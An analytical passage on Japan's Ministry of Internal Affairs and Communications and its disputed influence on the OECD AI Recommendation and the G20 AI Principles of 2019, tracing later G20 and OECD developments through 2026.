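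This likeness may be the best textual evidence of Japanese influence on the five principles, but these are standard aims of international development policy, and both texts cite the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals. The Japanese wording also dates from late March 2019, after CDEP had approved its draft, so the Japanese text could have borrowed from the OECD's. If the likeness does come from Japan, the credit belongs first to the Cabinet Office's group, not MIC.

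### Other possible sources of the wording

The list in MIC's Takamatsu handout is older than its rivals. According to the dates in MIC's table, the industry-backed Partnership on AI published its tenets in September 2016, IEEE released the first version of its *Ethically Aligned Design* that December, and the Asilomar Principles followed in February 2017. In *AI Governance in Japan Ver. 1.1* (2021), even METI's Expert Group on How AI Principles Should Be Implemented overlooks this and follows a Harvard chronology that starts with the Partnership on AI.

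The ideas in MIC's drafts were not unusual, so it matters less that MIC was first. Privacy, security and safety were already standard subjects of technology policy, and MIC drew on the OECD's own older guidelines for privacy and security. The only OECD entry in the privacy row of MIC's table is a reference to those guidelines.

The Commission's text fits the OECD's better than MIC's does. Its expert group published a draft in December 2018 and a final version in April 2019, with seven requirements:

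- human agency and oversight
- technical robustness and safety
- privacy and data governance
- transparency
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
- environmental and societal well-being
- accountability

All five OECD principles have a recognisable counterpart in the Commission's list, including the one on well-being, for which MIC had no principle. The Commission's title also contains the phrase "trustworthy AI", which appears throughout the Recommendation. MIC's drafts refer to people's trust in AI but do not use that phrase as a label. IEEE's list also includes human rights, well-being, transparency and accountability. The Commission and IEEE both had people in AIGO, so neither needed Japan to bring its ideas to the OECD.

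The OECD text resembles the Commission's more than MIC's, so treating similarity as proof of influence would mean giving the Commission more credit. But the similarity doesn't prove that the OECD copied the Commission. The two groups were working during the same winter, and the final European version came out after CDEP had approved the Recommendation.

The phrase "human-centric" is better evidence of MIC's influence. The 2017 draft's goal is a "human-centred" society. Two months later, the G7 ministers in Turin endorsed a "vision of human-centric A.I." In an annex to their declaration, quoted by Tsuchiya, they credited the Takamatsu meeting with starting the debate and cited MIC's guidelines as an example. The OECD then wrote of a "human-centric approach to trustworthy AI", so the phrase could plausibly have passed from MIC to the OECD through the G7. But the annex doesn't attribute the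 phrase to Japan, and "human-centred" was common in writing on technology long before 2017.

### Consistent with MIC's drafts, or derived from them?

In a consultation draft, AIネットワーク社会推進会議's *報告書 2019（案）* (2019), MIC's advisers wrote that Japan's experts had explained both MIC drafts and the discussions behind them to AIGO, and had contributed greatly to the original draft of the Recommendation. "For this reason", they wrote, the Recommendation is consistent with Japan's principles and guidelines. They also reported that members of a study group under the Conference discussed AIGO's draft with a representative of the OECD's secretariat at a workshop in Tokyo on 1 February 2019, eight days before AIGO's last meeting.

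The workshop is useful evidence because MIC's advisers saw the draft there while AIGO could still change it. The advisers' causal claim, "for this reason", is harder to accept. Two texts are consistent if a company can follow both without contradiction, and the Recommendation is also consistent in that sense with IEEE's principles and most of the Commission's. The OECD's text derives from MIC's drafts only if it would have been different without them. The advisers gave no example of a sentence that changed after the workshop or after the presentations to AIGO. Sudoh also chaired the body that made the claim and was one of the two experts it praised.

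Successive drafts of the Recommendation, with each delegation's comments, could settle the matter. The bracketed labour rights in MIC's table suggest what such papers might reveal.

### MIC's guidelines after the Recommendation

By August 2019 MIC was writing with reference to the OECD text. *報告書2019概要* (2019), AIネットワーク社会推進会議's summary of its report for that year, noted that the Recommendation gave only principles and general explanations, and that CDEP would take up practical measures separately. It offered the Conference's finished AI Utilization Guidelines partly as a contribution to that work.

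The guidelines keep the ten headings of 2018 but explain who should do what, and at which stage. For example, service providers should build in a way for a system to fail safely, check that training data are representative, and record where the data came from. In a worked example of a system that judges from camera images whether someone may commit a crime, the guidelines warn against targeting residents of particular areas and labelling images according to personal impressions. The Conference also set out trade-offs, such as the risk to privacy from keeping more records. All this is far more detailed than anything in the Recommendation.

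The guidelines' statement of philosophy also gained diversity, inclusion and a sustainable society, which were not separate items in the 2017 version. The advisers had checked the statement against the Social Principles, and the additions bring it closer to the OECD's first principle. Comparing the OECD text with MIC's August 2019 guidelines would therefore exaggerate how much the two had in common while AIGO was working.

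In April 2024 the government merged both sets of MIC guidelines with METI's governance guidelines. The current version is the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry's *AI Guidelines for Business* (2026), which, like the earlier guidelines, is not binding. Three of its ten common principles (education and literacy, fair competition, and innovation) come from the Social Principles. Collaboration, the principle most distinctive to MIC, no longer has its own heading. The summary in MIC's 2026 white paper lists connecting AI systems and following common standards as two points under innovation.

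## The G20 AI Principles and Japan's place in the OECD committee

Eighteen days after the OECD adopted its Recommendation, the G20 also had AI principles. Japan held the G20 presidency in 2019, and the *G20 Ministerial Statement on Trade and Digital Economy* (2019) names three Japanese ministers as chairs of the meeting in Tsukuba on 8–9 June: Hiroshige Seko of METI, Masatoshi Ishida of MIC and Taro Kono, the foreign minister. MIC therefore shared the credit with two other ministries from the start.

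The Japan Times (2019) reported on the opening day that AI had never been on the agenda of G20 talks before. It was still unclear whether the ministers would agree on principles, since China and Russia had not signed up to the OECD's. In a paper on its plans for the meeting, MIC said Japan should lead the discussion on the ethics and use of AI and promote a society without disparities in the age of AI.

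### What the ministers said about AI

The ministers gave AI four paragraphs, under the heading "Human-centered Artificial Intelligence". They committed to a human-centred approach "guided by the G20 AI Principles", which they attached as an annex, but they did not define "human-centred". They expected AI to help with economic growth and working conditions, and listed labour market transitions, privacy, security, ethics and new digital divides among the problems. They singled out small companies, for which adopting AI is disproportionately expensive, and promised special attention to developing countries. This emphasis on inclusion fits MIC's aim of a society without disparities, though it is a standard theme at the G20.

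The most obviously Japanese passage is about Society 5.0. The ministers said they shared the notion of a "human-centered future society" that Japan was promoting under that name. But Society 5.0 was the Cabinet's plan and not MIC's, and the paragraphs on AI do not mention MIC's guidelines. (The G7 ministers in Turin had cited them two years earlier.)

### The annex

The annex, *G20 AI Principles* (2019), is practically the OECD's text with American spelling. It has the same five principles and five recommendations, in the same order, and a footnote gives the OECD as the source. In August 2019 MIC's advisers described it as a text made by quoting the Recommendation. The annex was ready quickly because nobody had to write new principles between 22 May and 9 June.

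The annex does not help trace MIC's wording, because any MIC phrase in it must have come through the OECD. A match between the annex and MIC's drafts therefore adds no evidence beyond the match between those drafts and the OECD text.

According to 上河辺's paper for JIPDEC, Japan had proposed its own Social Principles to the G20. If so, either the other members did not adopt them or Japan came to prefer the OECD text. Preferring the OECD text would have been sensible, because thirteen of the G20's 19 member countries had just accepted the OECD's principles. As chair, Japan needed agreement within weeks and had little reason to start negotiating a second text.

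The G20 left out the OECD's definitions, including that of "AI actor", although the annex uses the term throughout. It also left out the instructions to CDEP on follow-up.

### "Supports" and "takes note of"

In the annex's opening sentence, which has no equivalent in the OECD text, the G20 "supports" the five principles but only "takes note of" the five recommendations. In diplomatic language, to take note of something is to acknowledge it without agreeing to it.

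The principles are mainly for those who build and operate AI systems, and the recommendations are for governments. The G20 governments therefore supported the guidance for companies and other developers but only noted the guidance for themselves. The OECD Council had recommended both parts to Adherents.

In their statement, the ministers described the second part as "guidance for consideration by policy makers" and called the whole annex non-binding. The OECD Recommendation isn't legally binding either, but the OECD expects its Adherents to do their best to carry it out. Informa Connect's June 2019 summary therefore overstates the strength of the agreement when it reports that the ministers endorsed the OECD Recommendation along with the principles.

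China, India, Indonesia, Russia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa were the six G20 countries that had not adhered to the OECD text in May 2019. They appear in the list of G20 members in *G20 and Artificial Intelligence*, by CAIDP, an American non-profit that works on AI policy, but not among the OECD's 42 Adherents. The European Union, also a G20 member, was not an Adherent either, but the European Commission had taken part in AIGO.

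The six countries accepted more on paper than might be expected. China and Russia, like the other members, supported the second principle, under which AI actors should respect "the rule of law, human rights and democratic values". But the annex includes no test of compliance and no consequence for failing to comply, so supporting the principle probably required little of them. Agreeing in Tsukuba did not make any of the six an Adherent, bring them under the OECD's monitoring, or oblige them to work together "in the OECD", as governments should under one of the recommendations.

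### How officials negotiated the text

Much of the work took place before the ministers arrived, in the G20's Digital Economy Task Force. Its chair in 2019 was Yoichi Iida, then MIC's director of international research and policy coordination. According to his biography on the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) website, the task force discussed data flows, prepared language for the ministers' statement and the leaders' communiqué, and discussed and endorsed the AI principles. A conference biography, Asia Tech x Singapore's *Yoichi Iida*, credits him with leading the discussion towards the adoption of the principles.

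Speakers usually supply their own biographies, so these are not independent accounts. But nobody seems to dispute that he chaired the task force, and this is the best-documented thing anyone from MIC did for the G20 principles.

Iida gave his own account in an interview for *Inside the OECD*, a 2022 publication by Poland's foreign ministry. He said he had received "tremendous support and guidance from OECD colleagues" in the task force, and cited the adoption of the AI principles as an example of their shared goals. An MIC official and OECD staff were working together to bring the OECD's text into the G20. This work helped spread the principles, whether or not Japanese officials wrote any of the wording.

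There is very little evidence of what other governments said. In *G20 countries support digital framework focused on people*, Petitjean reported for the Brussels news service Agence Europe that the principles had achieved "relative consensus". The word "relative" suggests there were reservations, but she did not say whose. The difference between "supports" and "takes note of" also suggests that at least one government was unwilling to endorse the recommendations. It need not have been one of the six, since a government could accept advice on labour markets or open data at the OECD, among similar countries, and still not want it in a G20 text.

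No known account names a country that objected to the AI principles themselves, although some of the six refused Japan on another digital matter the same month. At the Osaka summit, Japan promoted a separate declaration on the digital economy, linked to e-commerce talks at the World Trade Organization and to Prime Minister Shinzo Abe's plan for free flows of data across borders. India, Indonesia and South Africa declined to sign it, according to Digital Watch's *The G20 Osaka Data Track raises controversy*. They were evidently willing to refuse the host, so the most likely explanation is that they saw rules on data flows as a threat to their interests but not the AI principles.

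Petitjean also wrote that the OECD had based its guidelines on the EU's, so Japan's text was not the only one claimed as a source for them. Her claim has much the same weakness as MIC's, since she pointed to no borrowed passage.

### The Osaka leaders' declaration

The G20 leaders met in Osaka on 28–29 June and dealt with AI in one paragraph on innovation. In their declaration (2019), they committed to "a human-centered approach to AI" and said they "welcome" the non-binding G20 AI Principles, drawn from the OECD Recommendation. They did not restate the principles or mention the difference between the annex's two parts.

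The leaders' endorsement gave the text political weight, but they committed to a human-centred approach and only welcomed the principles. The G20 Research Group at the University of Toronto, which catalogues G20 leaders' promises, likewise recorded the approach as the commitment and put the welcome to the principles in square brackets. The international trade union bodies ITUC and TUAC were more hopeful in their assessment of the summit. They noted that the leaders had not gone into specifics but thought the principles "an important outcome to track".

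Two years later, Andrew Wyckoff, then the OECD's director for science, technology and innovation, wrote that Japan had always led the debates on digital policy in the OECD, the G7 and the G20, and that the G20 AI Principles were the prime example. He knew the work from the inside, but he was writing to give thanks for an award from MIC's minister, so he was unlikely to criticize Japan. His example was also the G20 text, not the OECD's.

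### Iida's chairmanship and the committee in 2019

CDEP elected Iida as its chair for 2020 on 21 November 2019, as MIC announced in *Yoichi Iida, Director of International Research and Policy Coordination* (2019). He took over in January 2020 and was still chair in November 2025. By then, the OECD had renamed the committee and he had become an adviser to MIC.

Iida became chair half a year after the OECD adopted the Recommendation, so he had no influence over it as chair. The chair during the drafting was Wonki Min of South Korea, who held the post for two years from 2017, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Dr. Jang Yong-seok Appointed Chair of OECD Science and Technology Policy Committee*.

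Iida's election as chair after the G20 meeting suggests that other governments did not think he had handled the AI principles badly. He told *Inside the OECD* that his work with the organisation in 2016 and 2019 had built trust between it and the Japanese government and had led to his becoming chair. But delegates also had other reasons to elect him, since he had worked in the OECD's secretariat in the early 1990s, in the division that later became the digital economy division, and had decades of experience in telecommunications policy. It was also not unusual for Japan to hold such a post. The same publication lists Japanese chairs for the committees on agriculture, corporate governance, and insurance and private pensions.

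Toshiya Jitsuzumi, who had argued for basic principles at the first meeting of MIC's AI Network Society Conference, was a vice-chair of CDEP from 2018 to 2019, according to his profile at IMMAA, an academic association for media management (*Toshiya Jitsuzumi*). A member of MIC's advisory body therefore helped to lead the committee while it prepared the Recommendation, which makes influence on the text more plausible than AIGO's membership list alone would suggest. But the profile has only two sentences on these posts and does not mention AI principles. As vice-chair, he may have helped to plan the committee's work or had a largely ceremonial role.

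### The working party, staff and money since 2019

According to the OECD's terms of reference for its AI experts, CDEP agreed in July 2019 to create a network of outside experts, which first met in early 2020, and in early 2022 CDEP turned the network's group on national AI policies into an official body, the Working Party on AI Governance. Its task is to oversee the OECD's work on AI and help governments put the principles into practice.

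Like other OECD members, Japan can nominate officials to the working party and up to two experts to each expert group, so a seat is not a sign of special influence. The working party also provides no evidence about the drafting in 2018.

People have continued to move between MIC and the OECD. Kasumi Sugimoto worked on cybersecurity, privacy and telecommunications policy at MIC and other Japanese agencies before joining the OECD's AI unit as a policy analyst. Her OECD profile, *Kasumi Sugimoto*, does not describe her as seconded, so she may have changed employers. Either way, the OECD has staff who know how MIC works and whom MIC can contact.

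It is harder to trace who funds this work. Under the terms of reference, the OECD does not pay its outside experts or, normally, their travel, so someone else has to, but the terms do not name the governments that do. At the Internet Governance Forum in June 2025, an OECD economist named Japan, Costa Rica, the UK, France and South Korea among the countries supporting a "toolkit" to help governments apply the AI principles. Digital Watch's *Open Forum #58 Collaborating for Trustworthy AI an Oecd Toolkit* (2025) gives no amounts, and "support" could mean money, staff or just speaking up for the project in a meeting. Costa Rica had started the project, which was to combine a self-assessment for governments with examples of policies from comparable countries. The OECD planned to hold the first regional workshop in Thailand, for south-east Asian countries.

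Iida chaired that session and another the next day. At the second, he said that Japan had proposed an international discussion on AI to the G7 and the OECD in 2016, and that this had "led to" the OECD principles, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Open Forum #30 High Level Review of AI Governance Including the Discussion* (2025). The OECD's Lucia Russo then said only that the OECD had started working with "countries like Japan" in 2019. She was not correcting him, and her colleague Jerry Sheehan had dated Japan's push to 2016. Still, Iida offered no new evidence for his claim, though his office gives him more opportunities to make it and probably a more respectful hearing.

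Japan's standing was at its highest in May 2024, when it chaired the OECD's annual ministerial council, as Digital Agency's *Digital Minister Kono attended the OECD Ministerial Council Meeting 2024* (2024) reported. At that meeting, the OECD revised the AI principles and added the clause on overriding and decommissioning AI systems that resembles MIC's 2017 draft. Since Japan chaired the council and Iida chaired the committee, Japan may well have influenced the clause, but that would not show what MIC contributed to the original principles in 2019.

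MIC remained active in 2025, when its parliamentary vice-minister, Hideto Kawasaki, attended the ministerial council and held talks with the OECD and Costa Rica on co-operation in information technology, according to *Results of the Visit to the French Republic by Mr. KAWASAKI Hideto* (2025). The OECD also hosts the company reports for the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7 initiative that Japan began in 2023, and seven of the first 20 came from Japanese companies. In June 2026, however, Finland chaired the council with South Korea and New Zealand as vice-chairs, and Japan's Digital Agency sent its own vice-minister, according to the agency's *Vice-Minister Misumi attended the OECD Ministerial Meeting 2026* (2026).

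### The G20 principles in 2025 and 2026

South Africa, one of the six G20 countries that had not signed up to the OECD principles in 2019, held the G20 presidency in 2025. Its digital economy ministers' meeting in Cape Town on 29 September and a meeting on AI the next day both ended without a joint declaration. South Africa issued chair's statements instead because the United States and others opposed a declaration, according to Iida's slides of November 2025.

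The first statement reaffirmed the 2019 principles. In the second, the G20's *Chair's Statement* (2025), South Africa acknowledged them as one of the G20's "previous commitments", alongside work by UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union. A chair's statement is the chair's own summary and doesn't need every member's consent, so this one is good evidence that South Africa still valued the principles but poor evidence of whether the United States, which had supported them in 2019, still did.

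Under the U.S. presidency in 2026, the G20 did reach a consensus. Ministers met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 1–2 September and agreed on a statement and a set of "Carolina Principles" for emerging technologies, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026). The Carolina Principles are also non-binding. They urge governments to regulate AI sector by sector and avoid creating new regulators for it, as Bloomberg reported in The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026). China, Russia and the EU agreed, though an EU commissioner said concerns about AI's risks remained, according to TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026).

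The G20 (2026) ministers mentioned the 2019 principles only briefly, in a companion document called the AI Prosperity Objectives. They acknowledged the importance of international co-operation, "including the G20's prior work on AI, notably the G20 AI Principles". They also recognised approaches that were "human-centric", a term Japan's presidency had favoured. Their predecessors in Tsukuba had used the verb "support" for the five principles, but the 2026 ministers reserved it for the Carolina Principles.

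This endorsement is weaker than the one in 2019, but the ministers issued it jointly, which they did not do with the South African statements. The two sets of principles do not contradict each other. The 2019 annex does not call for a new regulator, and it advises governments to review their rules to encourage innovation and competition. An American administration hostile to AI regulation could therefore mention the annex without compromising its position.

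The industry minister, Ryosei Akazawa, represented Japan at Chapel Hill, according to Jiji Press' *G20 Ministers Call for Curbing AI Development Regulations* (2026), so MIC was not the country's lead there. The G20 leaders were due to meet in Florida in December 2026 and could either repeat or drop the reference to the 2019 principles.
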